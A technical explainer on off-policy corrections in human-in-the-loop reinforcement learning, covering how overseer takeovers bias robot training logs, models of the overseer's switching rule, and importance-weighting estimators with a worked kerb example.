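# Off-policy corrections for training on mixed human and agent control data

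## How takeovers put two policies into one dataset

In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot controller learns a task by trial and error while a person, the overseer, watches and can take control. A takeover happens when the overseer replaces the agent's action with their own for one or more consecutive steps. Robotics groups work this way because physical trials take time, can break things and often make no progress without help. The training record therefore contains both the agent's actions and the overseer's. Off-policy corrections are methods for estimating from this mixed record how well the agent would do alone and how it should change.

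### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent observes a state (for a robot arm, camera images and joint positions), takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. An episode is one attempt at the task, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards often multiplied by a discount factor below 1. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy's value is its average return, and a value function gives the average return starting from a given state, or from a given state and action.

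In a supervised episode, the agent policy, π, chooses the actions except when the overseer is in control, when the human policy, π_H, chooses them. The gate, g, is the probability that the overseer takes over given the state, the agent's proposed action or the recent history. Together, the two policies and the gate form the behaviour policy, μ, which produced the actions the robot carried out. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) write μ as a mixture in which the gate sets the share of each policy. The target policy is the one whose value we want to estimate or improve, usually the agent acting alone.

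Learning is on-policy when the target policy produced the data and off-policy when another policy did. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, an early formal treatment of human interruption by Orseau and Armstrong, compares a textbook algorithm of each kind. Sarsa, which is on-policy, updates the value of an action using the value of the next action actually taken. Q-learning, which is off-policy, uses the highest estimated value among the possible next actions, even if a different action was taken. Both use a bootstrapped target, which is a training target that includes the value function's own estimate at the next state.

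Versions of the same algorithm can respond differently to takeovers. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that one version of Sarsa converges to the same policy as Q-learning while another does not. The versions differ in whether the update uses the action the agent proposed or the action the environment received.

### One episode and its log

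*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes an episode with a takeover in the middle. A robot reaches for a mug and misses. An operator takes over by remote control and corrects the arm's motion, then the robot resumes and completes the task. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang et al., 2026) defines a segment as a maximal unbroken stretch under one controller. By this definition, the episode has three segments, and the middle one is the human-controlled segment.

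In other takeovers, the human never hands control back. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes brief corrections from human control that continues until the task succeeds. In the second case, the log contains no evidence of how the agent would have finished.

Gao and colleagues ask that intervention records keep the segments apart and preserve triggers, proposed and executed actions, and outcomes. For the mug episode, the record at the moment of the takeover would look like this:

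| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| State | Camera images, arm pose, empty gripper | Fixes the situation in which to compare the two policies |
| Proposed action | The agent's next motion command | Shows what the agent would have done |
| Executed action | The operator's motion command | Explains the next state |
| Controller | Overseer | Marks where segments begin and end |
| Trigger | Missed grasp | Gives evidence about the gate |
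| Outcome | Reward, and at the end the cause of termination and any reset | Separates a rescue from an autonomous success |

The log must also record, for each episode, which version of the policy was running, because the agent keeps changing during training. It must also mark whether the episode was assisted. Gao and colleagues insist on this mark even when the agent completes the last segment alone.

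Working systems often store less. Luo and colleagues label each step 1 for human control and 0 for autonomous control. These labels are enough to divide an episode into segments, but they don't record what the agent would have done while the human was steering. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, save an agent action alongside the human one, but only for the first step of each takeover. They sample this action anew from the policy at the handover. If the policy is stochastic, the new sample can differ from the proposed action that made the overseer step in, which makes it an unreliable record of what triggered the takeover, although it is still a valid sample from π.

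### The kerb example

A robot has to reach the other side of a road. From the start it takes one of two routes:

- Long, with probability 0.5, which earns a reward of 0.6 and ends the episode.
- Short, with probability 0.5, which earns nothing by itself and leads to a kerb.

At the kerb the robot proposes Push (drive straight on) with probability 0.8, for a reward of −1, or Wait with probability 0.2, for a reward of 1. Either action ends the episode, and there is no discounting. If nobody interferes, the expected return is

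0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1) = 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.0.

An overseer now watches the robot. Whenever the robot proposes Push, the overseer makes it Wait instead with probability g. Each takeover changes the reward from −1 to 1. The robot proposes Push in 40 of every 100 episodes, so the average logged return is 0.8 × g. The table gives the expected number of episodes per hundred.

| Path | Reward | No overseer | g = 0.9 | g = 1 |
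|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Short, robot proposes Wait | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Short, robot proposes Push and carries it out | −1 | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| Short, robot proposes Push, overseer makes it Wait | 1 | 0 | 36 | 40 |
| Average return | | 0.0 | 0.72 | 0.8 |

The agent is the same in all three columns. Averaging the logged returns at g = 0.9 gives an estimated return of 0.72 for the agent, but all of that return came from the overseer.

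Discarding the assisted episodes does not solve the problem. At g = 0.9, the 64 remaining episodes average 0.56 because the 36 deleted ones are those in which the robot was about to Push. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias. At g = 1, the filtered average rises to 0.67, and the log no longer contains any Push from which to learn how harmful pushing is.

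### Autonomous value, team value and best value

The 0.0 in the example is the autonomous value, which is the expected return of the agent policy if no takeovers occurred. The 0.72 is the value of the agent and overseer as a team, and it holds only for this overseer with this gate. The best policy takes Short, then Waits, and has a value of 1.0. Orseau and Armstrong formally make the same distinction between a base policy, an interruptible policy built from it, and an optimal policy that depends only on the environment.

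The plan for deployment determines whether the team value or the value of the policy acting alone matters. A firm that will keep an equally watchful overseer beside every robot can reasonably care about the team value. Langlois and Everitt describe the more usual case, in which a supervisor overrides a self-driving car during training but is absent afterwards, so the policy must not come to depend on the overrides. Luo and colleagues accordingly define their objective as expected return under autonomous execution. Their data still come from assisted episodes, so stating the right objective does not by itself remove the bias.

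Confusing the quantities overstates the agent's performance and can also reverse the order of two choices. At g = 0.9, logged episodes that begin with Short return 0.84 on average, against 0.6 for Long. For the agent alone, Short is worth −0.6. An algorithm that improves the first decision by logged returns will therefore favour Short. If behaviour at the kerb doesn't change, the autonomous value then drops from 0.0 to −0.6, while the team's average rises from 0.72 to 0.84 and the training curve would show progress. The reversal occurs when g exceeds 0.75.

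At g = 1, the team value does not depend on what the agent does at the kerb. A robot that always takes Short and always proposes Push has a team value of 1.0, the same as the best policy, but an autonomous value of −1, the lowest possible.

The error can also make the agent's actions look less valuable than they are. In Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Going out therefore brings an average reward of 0.5 per trip, which gives the robot a reason to stay in and sort, although carrying is the more important job.

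A robot and a human operator together can complete far more tasks than the robot alone. Fang and colleagues fine-tune a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes in images and a written instruction, on two-armed tasks such as putting a marker into a soft pouch and zipping it shut. Each round collects 100 episodes, and an operator takes over in about half of the failing ones and completes the task. Since their starting policy succeeds in 36% of trials on the pouch task, a round would log about 68 completed tasks (36 plus half of the other 64), close to double what the robot manages alone.

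Some value estimates do not correspond to any policy. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots learning from human interventions, examines a value function fitted directly to recorded returns, which estimates the average return over the whole data buffer. When the buffer mixes successful recoveries with failed attempts, the estimates become noisy and distinguish poorly between good and bad actions. If the buffer also includes data from many versions of the agent, as it does in continuing training, the average describes a blend of past agents and human help that nobody could deploy.

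### Distortions in actions, states and credit

The action distortion is the easiest to see. At the kerb, the agent policy chooses Wait 20% of the time, but Wait makes up 92% of the logged actions at g = 0.9. In real tasks, where actions are continuous, *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) describes a buffer that mixes steps close to the current policy with corrections that may be far from it. Importance weights, which rescale each logged action by how likely the target policy is to take it, address this distortion first.

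Unlike the kerb overseer, real overseers do not always substitute the right action, so the distortion in actions does not reliably pull towards better behaviour. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, in 24 runs with about 200,000 logged steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. They scored human actions with the value function of a separately trained reference policy. Human corrections scored lower than both that policy's actions and the participants' full demonstrations. The agent's final policy also preferred other actions in the same states, with estimated values at least as high. Humans and final policies both succeeded roughly 70 to 80% of the time, so the researchers attributed much of the gap to different ways of solving the task, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. The study is small, and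 its scores depend on the quality of the reference value function.

A takeover also changes where the episode goes next, which skews the mix of states in the data. The kerb example is too short to show this, because the episode ends at the step where the overseer acts. If the robot drove on after a Push, it would be in the roadway in 40 of 100 autonomous episodes but only 4 of 100 supervised ones at g = 0.9. The log would then contain plenty of data on situations that follow a human correction, but little on those in which an unsupervised robot most needs to act well. Correcting the action probabilities at a single step does not change this mix of states.

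Takeover states are an unusual sample. In the data of Teegavarapu and colleagues, the quality of the agent's action at a single moment hardly differed between states with and without a takeover. Progress over the preceding steps did differ, because people stepped in after the robot had stalled or lost ground. Human-controlled segments therefore tend to begin after something has gone wrong, and averages over them are a poor guide to the same actions taken earlier in an attempt that is going well.

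The third problem is credit assignment, and it affects actions that the agent itself chose. In the kerb log, the decision to take Short is credited with an average of 0.84 because the overseer usually rescues the agent afterwards. Fang and colleagues point out that, in general, if an episode succeeds after a takeover and the algorithm marks every step with that success, it reinforces the mistakes that made the takeover necessary. If the episode fails after a takeover, marking every step with the failure penalises the human's corrections.

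Liu and colleagues measured the effect on five real-robot tasks using HIL-SERL, a common baseline system that trains robots with human corrections. To find suspect stretches before a takeover, they trained a model on demonstrations to estimate task progress and flagged places where the estimate fell. On those stretches, HIL-SERL's value estimates exceeded the return recorded later in the episode by 0.019 to 0.114, depending on the task. The true overestimate is probably larger, because every episode in the comparison ended in success after human help, and the agent would likely have earned less than the recorded return on its own.

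### The assumption of no hidden information

Any correction has to account for why the overseer took over at some steps and not at others. The standard assumption is that the log contains everything the overseer reacted to. More precisely, among steps with the same logged state, history and proposed action, whether the overseer took over must be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Importance weights and value estimates from logged data both rely on this assumption.

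A variant of the kerb example shows what happens when the overseer acts on something the robot's sensors miss. Suppose the −1 for Push is an average over two situations that the sensors cannot tell apart: −3 when a car is coming and 1 when the road is clear, each half the time. The overseer can see the cars and stops Push exactly when one is coming. In the log these takeovers look random, with g = 0.5, and every Push that went ahead earned 1. An analyst who treats them as random concludes that Push and Wait are equally good and puts the autonomous value at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. The true value is still 0.0, and more episodes of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong figure.

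Even in ordinary systems, the log can leave out information the human acted on. An operator in the room sees more than a wrist camera does. Langlois and Everitt consider a supervisor who inspects the internal activations of the agent's network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied; a log of states and actions omits those activations. If people respond to a stall over many steps, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, a buffer of isolated single steps also leaves out the cause of the takeover, even though the full recording contains it. Keeping the steps in order fixes this.

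A car outside the camera's view is harder to identify afterwards. The trigger field is the only place in the log where it might appear, and only if someone asked the overseer and wrote down the answer.

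## Modelling the overseer's switching rule

Even if the log contains everything the overseer reacted to, we still need the probabilities of the logged actions under the behaviour policy μ to reweight them, and these depend on the gate as well as on the two policies. Overseers rarely state a rule for when they step in, so we have to model it. The form of the model depends first on whether the overseer takes over in response to the action the agent proposes.

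### Two formulas for the behaviour policy

Take an overseer who judges only the situation. In state s the human acts with probability g(s) and the agent with probability 1 − g(s). Action a can come from either of them, so

μ(a|s) = g(s) π_H(a|s) + (1 − g(s)) π(a|s).

*Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (2018) models the expert's decision to intervene at each step as a random yes-or-no draw with a probability that depends on the state. The agent is given neither this probability nor the expert's policy in advance.

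The overseer at the kerb behaves differently, because they step in only when the robot proposes Push. For action a to reach the environment, either the agent proposes a and the overseer lets it through, or the agent proposes some action b, the overseer stops it, and the human then chooses a. Adding up the second possibility over every b gives

μ(a|s) = π(a|s) (1 − g(s,a)) + π_H(a|s) Σ_b π(b|s) g(s,b).

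With g(kerb, Push) = 0.9 and g(kerb, Wait) = 0, Push has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and Wait has 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, which matches the log.

The first formula would give the wrong result here even with the correct takeover rate. Takeovers happen on 72% of visits to the kerb. Setting g(s) = 0.72 gives Push a probability of 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.224, nearly three times its real frequency, because the formula applies the same takeover rate to both proposals.

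The second formula also assumes that the human's choice doesn't depend on the action they stopped. This fails if, for example, a driver grabs the wheel because the car is drifting left and so steers right. In that case π_H(a|s) has to become π_H(a|s,b) and move inside the sum.

### Why updating the agent changes the mixture

Both formulas contain π, so μ changes as the agent learns. If the gate depends only on the state, the correction replaces the old π with the new one and keeps g(s). If the gate reacts to the agent's proposals, the human's share of control, Σ_b π(b|s) g(s,b), also changes.

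Suppose training lowers the robot's probability of proposing Push from 0.8 to 0.3. The overseer follows the same rule, but takeovers at the kerb fall from 72% to 27% of visits, and Push falls from 8% to 3% of logged actions. A buffer with equal numbers of old and new visits has an average takeover rate of 49.5%, which is wrong for both versions of the agent.

Because g(s,b) stays constant, we can estimate it and then combine it with the saved version of π that was running in each episode. Estimating g(s,b) is easiest when the log includes the proposed action at every takeover. If it doesn't, but we have the old policies, we can fit g(s,b) by averaging over the actions the agent might have proposed, though the estimate will be less certain.

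The change in takeover rate depends on what triggers the overseer to intervene. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) describes EGPO, in which a trained driving policy acts as the overseer and a switch function compares the agent's action with the expert's. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) compares this with a gate that intervenes only when the expert's action has a higher estimated value. Under the value-based gate, the takeover rate dropped quickly once the student policy took control. Under EGPO's gate it stayed high, because the expert took over whenever the student acted differently. In one driving scene, the student tried to overtake the car ahead, which the value-based gate allowed but EGPO's gate prevented.

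### Control that lasts several steps

The gate described so far makes a new decision at each step. Real overseers usually keep control for a while after taking over, so μ is no longer a function of the state alone. A robot arm may pass through the same pose twice, once under its own control and once in the middle of a human correction. The human is far more likely to choose the next action in the second case.

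Suppose an overseer takes control with probability 0.05 at each step while the agent is driving, and hands it back with probability 0.2 at each step while the overseer is driving. Takeovers then last five steps on average, and the overseer controls 20% of all steps. Fitting a single per-step gate to this data gives g = 0.2. Under that model, an agent in control keeps it for the next five steps with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33, but the true probability is 0.95⁵ = 0.77.

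The repair is to add the control mode, meaning who controlled the previous step, to the state. Write e(s) for the probability that the human takes control from the agent and r(s) for the probability that the human returns it. Then

μ(a|s, agent in control) = e(s) π_H(a|s) + (1 − e(s)) π(a|s),

μ(a|s, human in control) = (1 − r(s)) π_H(a|s) + r(s) π(a|s).

If the overseer reacts to proposals, the first line has the form of the kerb formula instead. Adding the mode to the state is enough only if the chance of release doesn't depend on how long the human has been in control. For takeovers of fixed length, the state must also include a step counter.

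Another solution is to treat a whole stretch of control as one decision. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an automated expert and a learner share each episode in blocks of k steps. At the start of each block, a random draw gives the whole block to the expert with probability λ, regardless of the state or who controlled the previous block. Who is in control therefore depends on the history within a block, but not at its boundaries. The paper connects this to the options framework, a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent chooses among courses of action that last several steps.

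### Reaction delay

People also need time to notice a problem and reach for the controls. At ten control steps per second, a half-second reaction time lets five more actions through. In the log, the overseer appears to have accepted those actions, and the takeover appears next to an action that may have been harmless, so a gate fitted to the current state and action will learn the wrong trigger.

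Remote operation adds network latency, which Xue, An and Yan imitated in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* by inserting random control delays into their driving experiments with human participants.

The fix is to let the gate depend on the recent history, h. Teegavarapu and colleagues write the mixture this way, with both the gate and the human policy depending on the last L states and actions:

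μ(a|h) = g(h) π_H(a|h) + (1 − g(h)) π(a|s).

This is the first formula with the history in place of the state. It suits most physical robots better than the kerb formula, since an operator watching an arm sees its past motion but not its next motor command. The kerb formula fits automated overseers that can read a proposal before the robot carries it out, and interfaces that show a person the robot's plan and wait before acting on it.

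### Fitting a gate to the control flag

The most direct way to estimate a gate is to train a classifier on the control flag, which marks each step as human or autonomous. The classifier takes the state, the control mode and some history, and outputs the probability of a takeover. Steps that follow agent control provide the data for estimating e(s), and steps within human-controlled segments provide the data for r(s). Pooling the two gives the misleading average seen in the last example.

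How much history to include depends on sample size. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, studied off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's return from another policy's data. They found that estimating μ from the same data used for the evaluation often gave a smaller error than using the true μ. With large samples, letting the estimate depend on history could reduce the error further, even when the true μ did not depend on history. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) gives a theoretical account and adds that the extra history may reduce accuracy with small samples. Takeover data are usually scarce, so it is safer to start with a few summaries, such as recent progress and time since the last takeover, than with the raw history.

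Xue and colleagues criticise a classifier of this kind in a driving example. The classifier predicted a high probability of a takeover at a safe step, probably because people had been overcautious near a danger zone. This is a fault if the classifier is used to decide when to call for help, but it is what we want when estimating μ, because μ has to include the overseer's needless takeovers too.

Differences between people are harder to handle. Suppose a cautious overseer takes over at some state with probability 0.5 and a relaxed one with probability 0.1, and each supervises half the episodes. The pooled gate is 0.3. But after one takeover, the cautious person is probably on duty, so the chance of another at the next such state rises to 0.43. The pooled gate therefore depends on history, although neither person's gate does. Recording who was supervising removes the problem. *Learning When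 a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) takes a similar precaution when modelling what people do after stepping in. It fits separate models for novices and experts to data from 27 participants, and gives each simulated user a typical correction distance that stays fixed for the whole run.

### Models built on the values of actions

A classifier needs examples of every situation in which people might step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace some of those examples with an assumption about motives. In their model the human has an action a in mind and compares it with what they expect the robot to do. The probability of a takeover is

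Φ(Q(s,a) − E[Q(s,a′)] − c).

Here Q is the value of an action, a′ is an action drawn from the human's mental model of the robot, and c is the effort of stepping in. The cumulative normal distribution Φ turns the result into a probability, which makes this a probit model. The mental model is necessary because the human decides without seeing the proposed action.

At the kerb, a human who knows the robot's habits expects its action to have a value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. With c = 1, the probability of a takeover is Φ(0.6) = 0.73 if the human has Wait in mind and Φ(−1.4) = 0.08 if the human has Push in mind. *MILE* also assumes that people are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. Under its rule, the human has Wait in mind 88% of the time, which makes the overall takeover probability 0.65.

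In this example, Wait makes up 98.5% of the actions during takeovers, well above 88%, because someone inclined to Push rarely intervenes. Korkmaz and Bıyık leave out this dependence of intervention on the intended action when they calculate the probability of a human action. For our purposes, π_H is what the human does while in control, so we should fit it to the takeover steps and not to separate demonstrations.

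In this model, the gate can also lag behind the agent. If training makes the agent safer but the overseer still expects it to behave as it did before, takeovers continue at the old rate. The gate then depends on what the overseer has seen of the agent so far, which no single episode contains.

Korkmaz and Bıyık fit the model by training two networks together, one for the mental model and one for the human policy. The loss combines the error in predicting the control flag with the error in predicting human actions. The method needs no reward function because, under its assumption about human choice, differences in log-probability can replace differences in value. Since the method is designed for imitation, the robot uses the human policy network as its own policy. Estimating μ requires keeping the human policy separate from the robot's policy.

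In the simulation experiments, the simulated human follows the probit model that the method assumes. The results therefore show that the fit works when the model is right, but not whether real people behave that way.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use a simpler rule for their simulated overseers. If a reference value function rates the expert's action more than δ above the agent's, a takeover happens with probability β, for example 0.95. Otherwise it happens with probability 1 − β. At the kerb, any δ below 2 would stop 95% of Pushes and replace 5% of Waits. Because the rule separates judging from acting, a simulated overseer can recognise mistakes that they could not correct well. When the authors made the reference value function worse, the policies trained on the resulting takeovers got worse too. They chose β and δ by hand and warn that the rule may not fully represent real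 people.

### When a program decides who is in control

Estimating the switching rule would be unnecessary if the gate were a program that recorded its own probabilities. Xue and colleagues train such a program, called a gating agent. It estimates the long-term value of handing control to the human and of leaving it with the learner, and requests a takeover when handing over has the higher value. After each takeover, the human rates whether the request was justified and whether this segment went better than the one before, and these ratings train the gating agent.

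The gate's output is always 0 or 1, so its probabilities are easy to record, but they are of little use for reweighting because a given version of the gate lets only one of the two policies act in each state. The paper's mixture formula also has the gate depend only on the state, which doesn't quite match the algorithm. Once the human takes over, they keep control for a fixed number of steps (four in the main locomotion experiments), whatever the gate would output during those steps. The learner then gets at least one step, even if the gate would request another takeover. Here too, the log has to include the control mode and a step counter. In the experiments with people, participants could also decline a request, so the true gate is the recorded request multiplied by the unknown probability that the person agrees.

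*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) comes closer to a gate with usable probabilities. A learned scheduler chooses between three controllers: the learning policy, a controller that steers back towards a successful demonstration, and a scripted plan. During training the scheduler is ε-greedy, so it usually picks the controller with the highest estimated value and occasionally picks at random. If all three controllers are available, the random pick is uniform and ε is 0.1, the scheduler picks the highest-valued controller with probability 0.933 and each of the others with probability 0.033.

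The probability of choosing each controller depends on details that change from one decision to the next. Each assisting controller is available only when it has a valid target or plan. The system also reserves windows in which the learning policy must act unassisted, so the probability of choosing that policy is 1. Since the scheduler keeps learning, nobody can reconstruct the probabilities later without its old versions. The system records which controller produced each step, but it would also need to store the probability of that choice when it is made for the record to be usable for weighting.

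Human takeovers remain outside the scheduler as a safety override. Across five robot tasks, people controlled 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL. Automated controllers did nearly all the other assisting, about 55% of steps. The unknown part of the gate is therefore small, but it isn't random, since most human takeovers came early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states.

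Lin and colleagues also tested a scheduler that kept the same availability rules and unassisted windows but chose among controllers with fixed probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. This gate would be much easier to document, but the final policies succeeded in 75% of trials on a ring-transfer task and 80% on towel folding, compared with 88% and 85% with the learned scheduler. Affinita and colleagues use a simpler rule that draws the controller for each block with one known probability that never reaches 1. The draws ignore the state, so the expert's and learner's blocks start from the same mix of states and their results are directly comparable. This isn't true of human takeovers, because people step in when something looks wrong.

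### When people step in

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested these assumptions about timing with eight people who had experience controlling robots remotely. The participants watched a simulated robot through two camera views as it trained with HIL-SERL's method, and could take over with a six-axis mouse.

The main finding, that takeovers followed stalled progress rather than a single bad action, is based on two measures. The first is the value of the current action divided by the value of the best action in the same state. The second is progress, measured as the change in the state's value over the last k steps, V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}). Progress was lower before takeovers than elsewhere for every participant and every task. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) also found that the decision to intervene depends on the preceding trajectory, and that a model using several features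 of the robot's motion predicted that decision better than one based on optimality alone.

The result is a little weaker because it may partly reflect the instructions given to participants. The paper describes them as intervening when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow, and their instructions may have used similar words. Fixed starting and goal positions may also have made stalls easier to notice.

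Teegavarapu and colleagues used these data to build a progress-based gate. It gives one probability of a takeover when progress over the last k steps is below a threshold δ, and another otherwise. They searched for the k and δ that best predicted real takeovers and used one setting, nine steps and −0.158, for all people and tasks. Because the threshold is negative, the estimated value has to fall noticeably to trigger the gate. This condition is narrower than "stalled progress" suggests, since a robot that merely stands still doesn't meet it.

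The researchers then tested three gates on held-out human data. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the gate predicted.

| Gate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human takeover rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Low value of the current action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Low recent progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |

The progress-based gate is the best of the three. Its precision is about twice that of guessing, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. It also needs the value function of a policy that already performs the task, which is rarely available when training begins.

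The paper's stronger-sounding evidence is a rank correlation of 1.0 between the algorithm rankings obtained with human supervisors and with the progress-based gate. Four participants supervised six learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, 48 runs in all, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. They then repeated the comparison with each simulated gate in place of the people.

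Six items have 720 possible orders, so a perfect match is unlikely to be chance. But random order is easy to beat when some algorithms fail outright within the training budget, as two of these did with human supervisors. With four different participants, two neighbouring algorithms could easily swap places, which would lower the correlation to 0.94. Three of the six algorithms are also closely related: Q-OIL, Q-OIL without its imitation term, and the method that Q-OIL becomes when its bonus is zero. And a ranking depends only on which algorithm does better, so the gate can rank the algorithms correctly even if its takeover probabilities are far off. The result supports using the progress-based gate to compare algorithms like these in simulation, but gives little reason to put the gate's probabilities into a formula for μ.

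### What a wrong gate does

In simulations by Teegavarapu and colleagues, changing the overseer's switching rule changed which algorithms performed well. HIL-SERL's method improved under random takeovers and did worse when takeovers followed low-value actions, while HG-DAgger, which imitates human corrections, did best under the second rule. Researchers who tune their method against a simulated overseer with an unrealistic switching rule may therefore choose the wrong method for real overseers.

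An error in the switching model enters the correction through μ and affects autonomous steps as well as takeovers, since the probability of an autonomous action includes the chance that the overseer let it through. Importance weights multiply these probabilities along an episode, so small errors at each step can add up to a large one. More data reduces the noise in the estimate but doesn't fix a formula that leaves out the proposed action or the control mode.

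The usual check is to hold out a random sample of steps, but this can miss this kind of error because the fitting and held-out steps come from the same versions of the agent. A better test is to fit the gate on data from early in training and use it to predict later takeovers. In the kerb example, a state-only gate would fail this test as soon as the robot learned to propose Push less often.

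## Importance weighting with an estimated human policy

Importance weighting uses μ to correct for the overseer's effect on how often each action appears in the log. It gives more weight to actions that the agent would take more often than the log shows, and less weight to actions that came mostly from the overseer.

### The weights and three estimators

For a single step, the importance weight of the executed action a is

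w = π(a|s) / μ(a|s).

Multiplying each logged reward by its weight and taking the average gives the reward that the agent would earn alone. Action a appears in the log with probability μ(a|s), so μ cancels:

Σ_a μ(a|s) × [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)] × r(s,a) = Σ_a π(a|s) r(s,a).

The cancellation requires overlap. It fails for any action that the agent may take but the overseer always stops.

The probability of a whole episode is the product of the probability of the starting state, the probabilities of the actions, and the probabilities with which the environment moves from one state to the next. The start and the environment are the same whoever is in control, so they drop out of the ratio and leave the product of the one-step weights:

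W = w_0 × w_1 × … × w_T.

This holds only if the overseer affects the world through the logged actions alone. If an operator reaches in and straightens the mug by hand, the next state changes in a way that no weight can account for. If μ depends on the control mode or the recent history, the denominator of each weight must depend on them too.

Three estimators use these weights:

| Estimator | Formula for n episodes | With the true μ and overlap |
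|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1/n) Σ W × return | Unbiased |
| Per-decision | (1/n) Σ Σ_t (w_0 × … × w_t) × r_t | Unbiased, usually less noisy |
| Self-normalised | Σ (W × return) / Σ W | Biased in small samples, right in the limit |

The per-decision form multiplies each reward only by the weights up to that step, because later actions cannot change an earlier reward. The self-normalised form divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes, which keeps the estimate within the range of the logged returns.

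### The kerb example reweighted

At g = 0.9, the agent proposes Push with probability 0.8, but Push makes up 0.08 of the logged actions at the kerb. The weight of Push is therefore 0.8 / 0.08 = 10, and the weight of Wait is 0.2 / 0.92 = 0.217. The overseer does not intervene in the choice between Long and Short, so both have weight 1.

| Path | Episodes per hundred | Weight | Reward | Contribution |
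|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 50 | 1 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Short, then Wait | 46 | 0.217 | 1 | 10 |
| Short, then Push | 4 | 10 | −1 | −40 |

The contributions add up to zero, so the estimate returns to the autonomous value of 0.0.

If a faulty model estimates the gate at 0.8, the weight of Push falls to 0.8 / 0.16 = 5, the weight of Wait rises to 0.2 / 0.84 = 0.238, and the estimate becomes (30 + 10.95 − 20) / 100 = 0.21. A smaller error in the other direction changes the estimate more: with the gate at 0.95, the weight of Push is 20 and the estimate is −0.40. Because the weight of Push is 1 / (1 − g), it is most sensitive to errors where the overseer is most vigilant.

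Correct weights average 1 over a large log, which gives a partial check on the model. The average is 0.81 with the gate at 0.8 and 1.40 with the gate at 0.95. In a log of 100 episodes, one more or one fewer Push changes the average at a gate of 0.8 by about 0.05, so the check needs a larger log. Self-normalising rescales the weights to average 1 but does not correct the errors in them. At a gate of 0.8, it moves the estimate from 0.21 to 0.26, which is further from the truth.

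Self-normalising does help in very small logs. In a log of ten episodes with five Longs, three Waits and two Pushes, the ordinary estimate is −1.63, although no policy can average below −1. The self-normalised estimate is −0.64.

### Two ways to get the denominator

The simplest way to get μ is to fit one model to all the executed actions, whether the human or the agent chose them. This needs no control flags, no proposed actions and no gate. But the model must reproduce a blend of two very different controllers, and it goes out of date with every update to the agent.

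The alternative, which copes with updates to the agent, is to put a fitted gate and a fitted human policy into the formula for μ, with the saved agent policy as π. This also limits the harm from a poorly fitted human policy. Since μ includes every action that the agent proposed and the overseer let through, μ(a|s) is at least (1 − g(s,a)) π(a|s), and the weight cannot exceed 1 / (1 − g(s,a)). At the kerb the overseer never chooses Push, so Push's weight equals this ceiling, which is 10. If μ is instead modelled by fitting directly to executed actions, the weight has no such ceiling and becomes enormous when the model gives a rare action almost no probability.

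When the log marks who was in control, we don't need the human policy. Each human-controlled step gets weight 0 and each autonomous step gets weight 1 / (1 − g(s,a)). At the kerb, Push has weight 10, the agent's own Waits have weight 1 and the overseer's Waits have weight 0, so the estimate is again (30 + 10 − 40) / 100 = 0.0. The drawback is that a single takeover removes the rest of the episode from the estimate.

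Estimating a human policy lets human-controlled steps count to the extent that the agent might have chosen the same actions. In the kerb example this gains little, since the average squared weight falls only from 8.2 to 8.04. With a robot arm, the agent may have almost no chance of producing the operator's exact motion, in which case the weights on human-controlled steps are close to zero anyway and the two methods nearly agree.

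### Why human actions are hard to fit

With only a few discrete actions, π_H is a short table of frequencies. Motor commands are continuous, so π_H is a probability density, and the errors in each dimension multiply. If a person's commands have a spread of 0.1 in each of six dimensions and the fitted model has a spread of 0.2 in each, the model's density at the centre is too low by a factor of 2⁶ = 64.

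People are also nearly deterministic at times. For example, an operator who holds the joystick at its stop sends the same command repeatedly. The likelihood of a Gaussian model fitted to such data can grow without limit as the model narrows around the repeated value. Setting a minimum spread prevents this, but the fitted density then depends mostly on that minimum.

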